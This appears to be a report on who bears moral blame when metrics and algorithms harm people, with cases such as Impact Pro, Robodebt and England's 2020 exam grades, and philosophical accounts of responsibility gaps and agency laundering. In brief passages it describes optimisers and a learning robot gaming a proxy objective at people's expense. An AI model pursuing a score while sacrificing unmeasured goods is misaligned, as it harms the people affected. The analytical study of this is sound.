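Moving an hour from checking to closing earns the employee another £15 and leaves her no more tired, so she spends all ten hours closing files and none checking them. Suppose her work is worth £10 × m × u to the employer, where m is the hours she spends closing files and u is the hours she spends checking them, because neither task has any value without the other. An even split would be worth 10 × 5 × 5 = £250, but because she does no checking, the employer pays £150 for work worth nothing.

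Cutting the rate to £1 doesn't help, because she still earns £1 for closing a file and nothing for checking it. But if the employer pays a flat £150 and asks for an even split, she loses nothing by agreeing, and the employer comes out £100 ahead. This assumes she will put in the ten hours without a bonus. If she would do much less, the employer has to weigh the effort lost without a bonus against the effort misdirected by one.

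Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be on other tasks that compete for the same person's time. They use this to explain why a fixed salary may be better for teachers than pay based on test scores, which could lead them to neglect students' curiosity and writing. Employers can also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, or forbid some activities instead of rewarding others.

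Real employees seldom neglect unmeasured work entirely. Kerr notes that some people care about doing a job well whatever the reward. An optimiser has no such motive, so it will give up any amount of an unmeasured good for a small gain in the score unless someone writes in a limit. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) gives the example of delivery rounds. A person who plans a round by hand tries to keep it short but cannot examine every route, so some slack remains, and the driver can use it to rest. An algorithm that minimises distance or time can remove that slack, even though nobody decided that drivers should rest less.

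Managers can also forget that a metric is only a stand-in and treat it as the goal, which accounting researchers call *surrogation*. They then have no reason to check how well the metric is working. In experiments, Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler found that paying people on a single measure of a strategy encouraged surrogation, and that paying them on several measures reduced it. Wells Fargo, the bank whose staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for, is a common example. The hospital team leader who took a cost forecast for a measure of risk had made the same mistake.

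### From a business goal to a target variable

In a machine-learning project, the people who choose the metric may not notice that they are choosing one. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, draw on six months of fieldwork inside an American company's data science team, where one of them worked as a data scientist. They followed a project for a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car and sells those details to dealers. A project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. What "quality" meant changed as the work went on:

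1. The business team agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance.
2. Dealers have different rules, so the team set out to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. But few dealers had told CarCorp whom they approved.
3. The team turned to credit scores instead. CarCorp had these for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges such as 476–525, so the data scientists would have to predict the rest.
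4. Different suppliers used different, overlapping ranges. Business analysts then pointed out that a score above 500 was widely thought to make approval much more likely, so the model only had to sort people into those above 500 and those below.

The cut-off was a way to reconcile some awkward ranges and make the data easier to clean, but it was also a value judgement, because it changed who might get a loan. Under the matching plan, CarCorp could still have sent someone with a score of 480 to the dealer most willing to lend to them, but with the cut-off it might never have passed on their details.

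Passi and Barocas don't think matching was obviously fairer than a cut-off. Matching would have repeated the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, while a cut-off might have introduced them to customers they used to ignore. Reasonable people could have argued for either, but the staff never explicitly debated the ethics. Nobody was harmed, because the model did little better than a coin flip and the company halted the project. One abandoned project can't show how common this is, although Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in the team's other work.

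Later interviews suggest this isn't unusual. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they decide what to predict. Several had a firm minimum for predictive performance, in one case 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They were more flexible about validity, meaning whether the target measures what they care about. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because performance, unlike validity, comes as a single number. If so, data scientists have the same weakness for countable standards that Kerr saw in managers.

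One of them had planned to predict heart complications in people with diabetes, found them too hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. This person was demonstrating a method and would have been stricter about a tool for patients. Another, who was building software to mark essays, borrowed the field's most prominent measure of accuracy. The model almost never gave the top mark, and some students submitted dozens of attempts to get it. Copying an established target is quick and easy to defend, which also helps explain why so many health-care developers predicted cost.

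Bellenguez and colleagues argue that some of the responsibility moves from the decision-maker to the analyst, whose methods and habits influence the objective. An analyst who specialises in shortest routes tends to see a transport problem as a matter of distance and leave out where the driver wants to stop for lunch. The decision-maker knows from experience which cases go wrong but cannot put all of that knowledge into rules. Each may assume that a given problem is the other's job. In this report's terms, both are metric-setters, even if the decision-maker approved the target without asking what it left out.

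### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. The problem is that so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Blaming only the organisation doesn't solve this because, as Thompson points out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), it either treats all the members as equally guilty or excuses them all.

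He thinks investigators can usually identify more responsible individuals than they do if they reject some familiar excuses. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Every possible replacement could say the same, which would leave nobody responsible for something that people plainly did. Another is ignorance. An executive does not have to foresee a particular subordinate's mistake to be responsible for it, only that mistakes of that kind are likely, as they are when people have strong incentives to finish quickly. By that standard, a manager who orders staff to match a predicted length of stay is not excused by not knowing which patient would go home too early.

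Thompson also recommends describing the harm narrowly. Nobody may be responsible for "the failure of the programme", but someone set the target, someone signed off the test results and someone decided not to read the complaints. Braham and van Hees go further in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009). They consider it hasty to conclude in principle that joint action leaves shortfalls in individual responsibility.

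Thompson accepts that the damage can exceed the sum of the individuals' faults, even after a careful search for them. He proposes naming people in advance to look for defects in how the organisation works and to correct them or recommend changes. These people need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine. If they neglect the job, others will know whom to blame next time. For a metric, a named person would have to review its effects on people, even if a committee chose it.

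Many hands is also the first of four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. She and her co-authors brought them up to date for machine learning in Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*:

- *Many hands* now include the makers of general-purpose models and toolkits, which other companies adapt for uses the makers may never have considered.
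- *Bugs* let developers present errors as a natural hazard of software. Machine learning adds statistical errors, which even a well-built model will make.
- *The computer as scapegoat* means blaming a machine that cannot bear blame, as if one blamed the bullet for a shooting.
- *Ownership without liability* means that companies claim strong property rights in software while using licences and terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what it does. Cooper and colleagues add that manufacturers may make a scapegoat of the human user instead, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

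When an algorithm pursues a badly chosen objective, nothing has broken, so a bug is a poor excuse. Organisations more often say that the system worked as specified, as Optum did about Impact Pro. Cooper and colleagues describe a version of this defence in which engineers who promise and deliver a tumour detector that is 94% accurate can treat the tumours it misses as a property of the system, even though people decided that 94% was good enough.

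Better record-keeping is only a partial solution. Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, distinguishes auditability, the ability to reconstruct a decision, from accountability, which requires someone who can justify the decision and answer for its consequences. He argues that organisations are getting better at the first while losing the second. He offers hypothetical examples instead of data, so the trend is unproven, but the distinction is useful because an organisation may have a complete log of who approved each version of a model and still have nobody who will defend the model's purpose.

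### The nearest human

When people look for someone to blame, they often settle on whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with little control over an automated system may take the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which many people blamed the operators. The operators thought a valve was closed because of an indicator light, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

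Office workers can end up in the same position. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2022), in *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?*, describe caseworkers whose employers introduce decision software without consulting them. The caseworkers must check its suggestions critically, often without enough training and while handling more cases than before. They have less influence on the decisions but remain responsible for them. Adensamer and colleagues conclude that nobody should be assigned more responsibility than they have practical power to decide. According to an essay on AIhub, these workers also prevent many failures by quietly correcting the system, and the AI then gets the credit for being reliable.

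A caseworker can correct an output that is obviously wrong. But when the target itself is harmful, a caseworker who keeps overriding outputs that correctly follow it will look like they aren't doing their job.

### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England, including A-levels, which decide most university places. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to ensure as far as possible that standards held and that the spread of grades resembled that of earlier years. Unlike in Robodebt, a signed public letter stated the aim.

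Teachers gave each pupil a grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's model did not use the teachers' grades. It took the school's results in that subject over the previous three years, adjusted them for the current pupils' earlier exam results, and assigned the resulting grades to pupils in the order the teachers had ranked them.

Suppose a class has 20 pupils, and the school's past grades were 10% A, 30% B, 40% C and 20% D. If this year's pupils did about as well in earlier exams as previous pupils did, the model awards 2 As, 6 Bs, 8 Cs and 4 Ds. The best pupil cannot get an A*, the top grade, however good she is, because nobody at her school got one in those years. Four pupils get a D even if all of them would have earned a C.

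On 13 August pupils learned that the model had lowered about 39% of their teachers' A-level grades. The model had done well by its own measure, since 27.6% of grades were A or A*, close to the 25.2% in 2019. But fee-paying schools gained more top grades than comprehensive schools, partly because they had more small classes, for which Ofqual relied on the teachers' more generous grades. After days of protest, the government and Ofqual let pupils have their teacher's grade if it was higher, and the share of top grades rose to about 38%.

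Under the accuracy test, the objective caused the harm to the brilliant pupil, because a model that perfectly reproduced past results would still have denied her the A*. Perfectly predicting each pupil's exam score would have prevented the harm, but nobody had the data to do that, and the minister's direction was about the overall distribution of grades.

The algorithm had done roughly what Williamson asked for, but on 26 August Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The phrase suggests that the program had changed in a way its makers did not intend, which makes this a clear case of the computer as scapegoat.

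Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, had resigned the day before. On the day of Johnson's remark, the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior official in the education department, would leave because the prime minister wanted new leadership there. Williamson apologised and kept his post for another year. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that doing so often ends the search for others who were responsible. In this case, officials bore the consequences of a failure that resulted partly from the aim their minister had set.

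Collier doesn't fit the moral crumple zone very well, because she had far more control than an operator at a panel. Ofqual designed the model, tested it and decided how to treat small classes. It could have told the minister more forcefully that keeping the national grade distribution steady would give many individuals unfair grades. She deserved some of the blame, but not Williamson's share as well.

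Williamson had a defence too. Ofqual had held grades roughly steady for years so that an A meant much the same to an employer whichever year a pupil earned it, which was a reasonable aim for the country as a whole, and he said the regulator had assured him the system was fair. What he did after people warned him is harder to defend. Jon Coles, a former senior official in his department, wrote to him in July with concerns about the model, and Scotland abandoned a similar scheme two days before England's results came out. By then Williamson had good reason to ask what would happen to a strong pupil at a weak school.

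The involvement of many people made blame harder to assign here, but anyone could read the letter and see who had set the metric. The decision was auditable in Heilbrunn's terms, yet the minister who made it did not lose his job over it.

### What happens without a metric

The grades that replaced Ofqual's depended on teachers' judgement, which is also fallible. In a 2016 study of university applicants, the economist Gill Wyness found that only 16% achieved the grades their teachers had predicted, while 75% did worse. Among high achievers, teachers were more likely to underestimate those from poorer backgrounds. Those predictions served a different purpose from the 2020 grades, but they give little reason to think that teachers' judgement is neutral.

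Bad discretion is also harder to expose. Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day, and critics could soon explain which pupils the model had hurt and why. No comparable document explained why one teacher was generous and another strict. Adensamer and colleagues call prejudice in individual decision-makers "retail bias" and prejudice in an automated system "wholesale bias". Wholesale bias affects far more people, but it leaves a consistent pattern that outsiders can find. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the racial gap in Impact Pro because the algorithm had scored everyone by the same rule, but they would have struggled to measure one across thousands of separate referrals by doctors.

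Metrics can expose the harm that other metrics cause. At Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands, managers in the 2000s concentrated on finances and waiting-time targets while basic nursing care failed, and some patients went without food, water or help to reach a toilet. Relatives complained, with little effect. The regulator opened an investigation in 2008, partly because statistics showed that the hospital's death rate was unusually high.

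## Can someone be morally to blame for a harm that nobody aimed at?

People can deserve blame for harm they never wanted. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is to blame, even though he didn't mean to hit anyone. Gavin Williamson did not set out to give strong pupils at weak schools low grades, and nobody seems to have wanted Impact Pro to pass over sick Black patients. The lack of intent counts in favour of the people involved, but they can still be to blame.

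Philosophers usually blame someone for a harm only if the person had enough control over what happened and either knew what they were doing or had a duty to find out. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham break this down using H.L.A. Hart's example of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. The captain had a duty to keep the ship safe, and his drinking explains the wreck. He also had the capacity to act otherwise, unless an illness drove him to drink. Capacity includes access to the relevant facts, and Rubel and colleagues count whatever a person could have learned under reasonable conditions. Otherwise, people could escape blame by deliberately avoiding the facts.

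### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers think that with certain machines, nobody meets these conditions. They call this a *responsibility gap*: harm occurs, and no one meets the conditions for being responsible for it. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the idea in 2004. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do.
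2. Normally the manufacturer passes that control to the operator by specifying how the machine behaves. The operator is then responsible if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer if it doesn't.
3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast, has more information than the operator or runs where no expert is available.
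5. Therefore nobody has enough control to be responsible for what it does.

Matthias adds that society cannot do without such machines, so it cannot avoid the gap by banning them.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but it leaves open what a person has to control. A hospital executive who does not choose each patient's score still chooses, or at least approves, what the score predicts and what a high score entitles a patient to. Those choices caused the harm in the Impact Pro case.

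The second premise counts against a responsibility gap when a system has behaved as specified. In Matthias's example, someone who uses a candle in the normal way and burns down the house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A system with a harmful objective is like the burning candle, because it behaved as specified and someone chose to run it. But the comparison assumes that the operator knows the specification. The hospital team leader who believed that a cost forecast measured risk did not know it, so part of the responsibility stays with the developer.

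Robodebt shows how the third premise can fail outright, since dividing a year's wages by 26 involves no learning. Where a system does learn, its operators may still be able to predict what kind of person it will harm, even if they can't predict which individuals. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge in a footnote, arguing that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. That is fair if the harm is an error, but if an objective will predictably hurt people with irregular wages, officials can know that they should not adopt it without knowing who those people are.

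Matthias may have mistaken a harmful objective for an error in one of his examples. A set of lifts learns to minimise passengers' overall waiting time and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Matthias treats this as the kind of mistake that a learning system has to make on the way to its best performance. But suppose 40 people are in the lobby, and fetching the executive would delay each of them by a minute. Fetching him would add 40 minutes to the total wait and leaving him would add only 30, so a perfect system would leave him. Anyone who chose to minimise the total could have foreseen that this allows a very long wait for one person, and could have set a maximum wait.

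The fourth premise matters less for objectives than for individual errors. Nobody can check every decision a fast system makes, but whoever set the metric can review the results after a month and change the target.

Matthias's argument is stronger when a system meets its objective in a way nobody thought of. He imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then knocks over a small child. The designers wanted longer battery life and may never have considered galloping. They controlled the objective, so their blame depends on whether they should have foreseen that a robot free to change its gait might move dangerously in a home with toddlers. This is harder to judge when a system can find more unusual solutions.

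### Replies to the argument

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) doubts that anyone has specified when responsibility gaps occur. He counts a case as a gap only if a system's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible for what it did. He imagines an engineer who sends out an unpredictable vehicle without trying to identify the risks. If it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame, however autonomous it is. The same is true of people who know of a high risk and ignore it, or who want the harm. A gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to describe such a case.

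Most of the cases in this report fail his test for a gap, because someone could have asked an obvious question and didn't. If everyone involved with a metric had taken reasonable care, the harm would be an accident, and the machine's autonomy might have little to do with it.

Königs also thinks that responsibility gaps, if they exist, are not much to worry about. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this makes no sense, because calling something a gap already implies that something which ought to be there is missing. The dispute is partly about the word, since Königs accepts that he would deny that gaps exist if the definition required it to be appropriate to hold somebody responsible.

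In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that such a gap exists. According to Danaher's summary in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Tigard argues that there is no gap if someone can trace the harm to a responsible human, and that if nobody can, it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible. The second half of this argument seems too quick, because a patient's family may be wrong to demand that somebody be punished and still be right to demand an explanation.

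Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* builds a theory on that difference. It starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to dismiss the death as bad luck. He owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he took care and could not stop in time. In Kiener's view, a person must answer for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. Since many people help to build and run an AI system, he expects too many answerable people rather than too few. This view suits harmful metrics well, since a metric-setter who ran a trial, consulted the people affected and still chose badly owes them an explanation, though perhaps not an apology for carelessness.

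In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think the debate has treated four different problems as one. There is a gap in culpability when nobody deserves blame, in moral accountability when people cannot explain their own decisions to each other, in public accountability when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, and in active responsibility when people do not see, or do not act on, their duty to prevent harm. Bureaucracies and companies produced these gaps long before AI, so none of them requires a machine that learns.

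The gap in active responsibility fits the choice of a metric best, because it opens before any harm occurs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an IT manager who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that limiting its effects on people's well-being is not her job. They don't think unpredictability excuses managers. If a car company's manager knowingly puts a vehicle on the road when nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, they write, she "could and should have known better".

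Their remedy is to design organisations for "meaningful human control". They require "tracking", meaning that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and "tracing", meaning that at least one person understands both the system's limits and their own moral role in what it does. Tracing would have helped with Impact Pro, where no one person seems to have understood both the score and its effects. Tracking depends heavily on whose reasons count as relevant, because the call router that disconnects difficult callers responds perfectly to the operations director's reasons while ignoring the callers'.

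Danaher, by contrast, welcomes some responsibility gaps. A doctor who must choose which of two patients to save wrongs one of them whatever she decides, and may feel guilty for years. If a machine makes the choice and nobody is responsible for it, she is spared some of that burden. Danaher claims only that this relief is sometimes worth having. Where people have chosen what the machine maximises, it may spare the doctor without removing the human choice, because whoever decided to rank patients by age or chance of survival has already made it.

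### Means and side effects

If a metric-setter could foresee the harm, it still matters whether they intended it. Philosophers often defend this distinction with the *doctrine of double effect*, which they usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Under the doctrine, a person may do something that has a bad effect if:

- the act is not wrong in itself;
- the person intends only the good effect;
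- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
- the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

A doctor may therefore give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve pain, even if it might shorten the patient's life, but may not kill the patient to end the pain.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who defended double effect, argued in her 1961 essay *War and Murder* that people intend the means they choose as well as the end, and that they cannot change this by telling themselves they are thinking only of the end. On Anscombe's view, an executive could not use double effect as an excuse by saying that she intended only to save money.

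Whether denying care is a means to a savings target or a side effect of it depends on the size of the target. Suppose an insurer pays for 1,000 days of rehabilitation a month, and patients could safely do without 100 of them. Managers could meet a target of 80 days saved without touching any care that patients need. If reviewers make mistakes and refuse some of that care anyway, the harm is a side effect. But a target of 150 days requires them to refuse at least

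150 − 100 = 50

days that patients do need. An executive who knows this and sets the target anyway has chosen the denial of needed care as her means. By Anscombe's reasoning she intends it, however much she regrets it. The accuracy test gives the same result, since perfect reviewers could meet the 80-day target without hurting anyone, but no reviewer could do that with the 150-day target.

Robodebt's planners were in a similar position if they realised they could not reach $1.1 billion with debts they could prove. Impact Pro was different because leaving out the sicker Black patients did not help a hospital save money, so their exclusion was neither the hospital's end nor its means.

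The executive with the 150-day target could reply, more cleverly, that she intended only to stop paying for 50 days and would be delighted if the patients recovered anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett illustrated this difficulty with a bomber who attacks civilians to frighten their government into surrender. Strictly, the bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. Philippa Foot had already suggested that some effects are too close to an act for anyone to separate them from it, so someone who blows a man to pieces cannot claim not to have intended his death.

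Refusing to pay for care is not that close to causing suffering, because a family might pay or a patient might recover early. But the executive still intended the refusals. If the insurer had promised to cover the care, refusing it wrongs the patient whether or not the patient gets worse, so she intended a wrong even if she didn't intend the pain.

Some people doubt that the distinction between intended and foreseen harm matters this much. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick proposed treating all foreseen consequences as intended, and Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest that ordinary people often call a harmful side effect intentional. The doctrine of double effect also doesn't excuse every side effect, because the benefit must still justify the harm. An executive fails that condition if she sets a target to improve quarterly results while foreseeing that it will leave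 frail people without care, even if she doesn't intend that harm.

### When is it blameworthy not to ask?

The executive may have wrongly believed that patients could do without 200 days, when they could do without only 100. Whether that excuses her depends on how she came to believe it.

In 1983 the philosopher Holly Smith analysed what she called culpable ignorance, using the case of a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. He doesn't know about the risk because he hasn't read a recent issue of a medical journal that explains it. Smith separates his earlier failure to read the journal from the later act that it leads to. The doctor meant well when he treated the baby, so if he is to blame for the injury, it is because he hadn't read the journal.

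Philosophers disagree about when carelessness is blameworthy. Gideon Rosen argues that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier wrong that the person knew was wrong. He would excuse the doctor if he honestly forgot about the journal, and because people rarely neglect their duties knowingly, he would excuse many others too. George Sher and others reply that carelessness can be blameworthy even if the careless person never noticed it. Königs describes this view as common but not universal. He adds that if negligence did excuse people, the lack of blame would have nothing to do with the machine.

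Rosen's standard seems too lenient for people who choose metrics. Their job includes asking what a metric leaves out, much as a doctor's job includes reading about dangerous treatments. A director who never thinks to ask has failed at the job. But directors can't be to blame for every question they fail to ask, because then nobody could approve a target without being at fault.

How much a metric-setter should have asked depends first on the stakes and on how much work it would take to find out. A hospital that ranks patients for extra care should do the research that a company ranking its newsletters by clicks could reasonably skip, especially when the hospital already holds the records it would need to compare patients' scores with their health. Warnings also matter, so Williamson had less excuse after Jon Coles wrote to him.

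A person's reason for not asking can make the failure to ask worse. The mathematician W.K. Clifford described a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe, talks himself out of his doubts and collects the insurance when it sinks with everyone aboard. The shipowner sincerely believed the ship was sound, but Clifford thought him guilty because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. A manager who likes the savings figures, and so doesn't look into where they come from, resembles the shipowner more than the doctor.

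Blame also depends partly on whether checking would have helped. Suppose a director approves a target without a trial, and the target causes harm that takes ten years to appear, so a trial would have found nothing wrong. The director was careless and deserves criticism for it, but running the trial would not have prevented the harm.

### Can a company be to blame when nobody in it is?

Sometimes each person has a fair excuse, but the organisation as a whole still seems to have behaved badly. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be responsible in its own right. They set conditions much like those for an individual. The group must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes.

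A group can reach a judgement that none of its members holds, and the argument relies on this. Suppose three hospital directors agree to rank patients by predicted cost only if three conditions hold: cost tracks need, staff will check low scores, and patients can appeal. They vote on each condition separately.

| | Does cost track need? | Will staff check low scores? | Can patients appeal? | Should the hospital adopt it? |
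|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every point passes by two votes to one, so the board adopts the score, although all three directors think it shouldn't. The board judged the score to be safe, though it would be odd to say that any of the directors did. List and Pettit worry that if only individuals could be responsible, people would have an incentive to organise themselves so that no one was ever responsible.

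One objection is that blaming the hospital excuses the directors. Each director thought the decision was wrong and could have said so after seeing the result. They also chose to vote point by point. List and Pettit's example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* has a similar weakness. The ferry capsized in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, which supports blaming the company. But it also described managers who had dismissed captains' requests for a light to show whether the doors were shut, and those managers could have acted differently.

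List and Pettit accept that individuals can also be responsible, for carrying out a group's decision or for how they designed the group, so the company's blame adds to theirs. In practice, people may still stop looking once they have a company to blame, so it is safer to look for responsible individuals first and treat the company's blame as covering whatever remains. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether a company's responsibility is really its members', since they think that if it is, the members are the ones who have been hiding it.

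### Agency laundering

Hiding it is agency laundering, which is a wrong of its own. Rubel and colleagues compare it to the way criminals mix illegal cash with the takings of an honest business. In their definition, a person or organisation launders its agency if:

1. it is morally responsible for some area of activity;
2. it gives a process, a machine or another person a causal part in what happens there;
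3. it presents that process as relevant, neutral or reliable, openly or by implication;
4. this obscures how much it contributed itself;
5. as a result, it fails to give an adequate account of events for which it is responsible.

They begin with a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She could do it herself, but to avoid a row she appoints a committee whose members she knows agree with her. When colleagues complain, she tells them the committee decided. In a second version, the chair also expects the committee to abolish the subject, since any full committee would have the same majority, but she delegates because she believes in democratic government. The first four conditions may hold in both versions. Only the first chair fails the fifth, because she owes her colleagues an account of how she arranged the result. The second chair owes them an account of why she set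 up a committee, and she can give an honest one.

Rubel and colleagues draw a similar contrast at Uber. The app used to remind drivers when they were close to an earnings goal. That may be manipulative, but Uber openly described it as a way to encourage driving, so they do not count it as laundering. The app also told drivers when to expect "surge" prices, which pay more because passengers outnumber cars. Drivers who followed the advice increased the number of cars and sometimes found that the higher price had gone. Uber had designed the pricing and sent the prompts, but it obscured both by talking about a market, as when its co-founder Travis Kalanick said that "the market is setting the price".

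Their example from Houston involves a bad proxy. From 2012 the city's school district used commercial software that scored teachers by their students' progress in tests, and it removed between 20% and 25% of those rated ineffective in the first three years. The district defended the scores as a reliable measure of student progress. Even if they were, teachers account for only part of that progress, and most studies find their contribution to be small. The teachers were told that they had lost their jobs for being ineffective, which the scores could not establish. Optum defended its model in much the same way, saying that it predicted cost very well.

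Whether a decision counts as laundered depends mostly on the fifth condition, and people can disagree about how full an account has to be. Laundering is also separate from harm. Williamson stated his aim in a public letter to Ofqual, so he did not launder that decision when he made it, though the aim still hurt pupils. A manager could also launder a sensible decision.

Rubel and colleagues point out that talk of a responsibility gap can be a form of laundering. If a toy company sells an untested learning robot and then says that nobody could have predicted what it would learn, the company is using the robot's opacity to avoid explaining why it skipped the tests. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, warn that telling people why an algorithm decided against them can also shift some of the blame onto them,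 by making it look as if they had control over the result.

### An executive, an analyst, a vendor and a caseworker

Suppose an agency gives 1,000 people ten hours of help at home each week. An executive has to cut 1,000 of those 10,000 hours and tells her staff to do it with as few complaints as possible, because she assumes that people who really need the help will complain if they lose it. An analyst turns this instruction into an objective for a vendor's software, which predicts who would complain about losing five hours a week and takes five hours from each of the 200 people least likely to complain.

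It happens that 200 of the clients have dementia and live alone. About 2% of them would complain, compared with 30% of the others. Cutting 200 of the others would produce

200 × 30% = 60 complaints,

while cutting the 200 people with dementia produces four. The software does exactly that. Some of them stop eating properly, and the agency records a successful month. Better predictions would not have protected them, and nobody wanted them to go hungry.

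The executive had the most control, since she set the target and chose complaints as the sign of harm. She intended the cuts. If other clients had 1,000 hours to spare, the hunger was a side effect of how she made the cuts, but if she knew they didn't, she chose to take help that people needed. Even if she never thought about people who can't complain, her ignorance is culpable, because an agency that looks after people with dementia knows that many of them cannot use a complaints line, and asking would have taken one meeting. If she then tells the families that "the system" allocates hours neutrally, according to need, she is also laundering her agency by presenting her own choices as the algorithm's. Telling them the truth would avoid that further wrong but would not reduce her blame for the harm.

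The analyst's blame depends on what he saw and what he did about it. He had the complaint rates, and a difference between 2% and 30% should have made him check who was in each group. If he noticed the problem and said nothing, he is more to blame than if he missed it. If he warned the executive in writing and she overruled him, most of the blame moves to her, though he still had to decide whether to build the system. In *Intention*, Anscombe discusses a man who pumps water into a house, knowing that someone has poisoned it, and says he is only doing his usual job. She allowed that he might not intend the poisoning, but he still knows the water is poisoned, just as an analyst who noticed the problem would know about the harm.

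The vendor did not choose the target, and it deserves little blame if it sold a general-purpose tool without knowing how the agency would use it. But suppose the vendor had seen another customer try the same objective, and had seen the cuts fall on people with dementia. The agency didn't know this, and the vendor could have warned it in an email. If the vendor kept quiet to protect the sale, it would be seriously to blame. It could not excuse itself by saying that machine learning is unpredictable, since it had seen the same thing happen before.

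The caseworker knows more about the harm than anyone else involved but has the least power to prevent it. She has 40 clients, the software has cut the hours of eight of them, and the agency lets her reverse two decisions. She visits all eight and finds that five are missing meals. She is not to blame for the three she cannot help, provided she uses her two reversals on people who need them and reports the other three cases to someone who can act. If she tells nobody what she found, she is to blame for her silence, though less so if the agency punishes staff who speak up. On Kiener's view, she may owe the families an answer even if she did everything right, because she carried out the cuts and it was her job to look after these clients. She can tell them what she saw, what she reported and who set the target.

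## Does giving a goal instead of instructions change behaviour and blame?

The executive who cut home-help hours told her staff how many hours to save and left the software to work out who would lose them. She might have hesitated if she had needed to name 200 people with dementia. Researchers have tested whether people ask for worse things when they only have to state a goal, and whether observers then blame them less. They have also begun to test what AI agents do when a target is hard to meet honestly.

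### Reporting a die roll through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people to report die rolls they had watched in private. Each person reported ten rolls and earned the reported number in US cents for each, so honest reporting paid about 35 cents on average and claiming a six every time paid 60.

The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four ways of reporting. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three delegated to a machine, one by writing a rule for each possible roll, one by choosing one of three sets of example reports to train it on, and one by setting a seven-position dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, with 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results for people who delegated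 were nearly the same in both studies.

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through rules | about 75% |
| Through examples | about 50% |
| Through a goal | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues suggest that vagueness makes cheating more comfortable. Someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" can see that it is a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the same result without stating the lie. But honesty also fell among people who had to write explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, so vagueness may not be the whole explanation.

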